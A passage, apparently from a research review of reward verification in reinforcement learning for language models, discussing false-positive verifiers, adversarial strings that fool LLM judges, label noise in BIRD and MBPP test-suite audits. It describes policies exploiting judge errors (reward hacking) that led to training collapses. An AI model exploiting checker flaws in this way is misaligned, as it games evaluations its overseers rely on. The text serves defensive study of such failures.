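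Rechecking rejected answers has its own risk, because it can only add acceptances. Gupta and Joshi point out that the false positive rate of *TinyV*'s model is unknown. If the model accepts some kind of empty answer, it adds an exploitable error to a rule that had none. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers targeted such errors by searching a judge's own outputs for strings it would wrongly accept, then fine-tuning the judge on those strings. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

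A better checker doesn't help when the answer key is wrong, so the labels need to be reviewed. On the same 600 BIRD questions, correcting the items by hand improved every model, while using the formula to adjust rewards for the noise rate gave no reliable gain. Letting the policy propose replacement labels takes less manual work. Yang and colleagues did this with online label refinement, which raised scores outside competition mathematics as well, by an average of 3.3 to 4.6 points.

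An audit of test suites can identify which ones most need repair. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst suites in MBPP removed about half of the rewards for wrong programs. But those suites had lowered the policy's accuracy very little, so fixing them could not raise it much.
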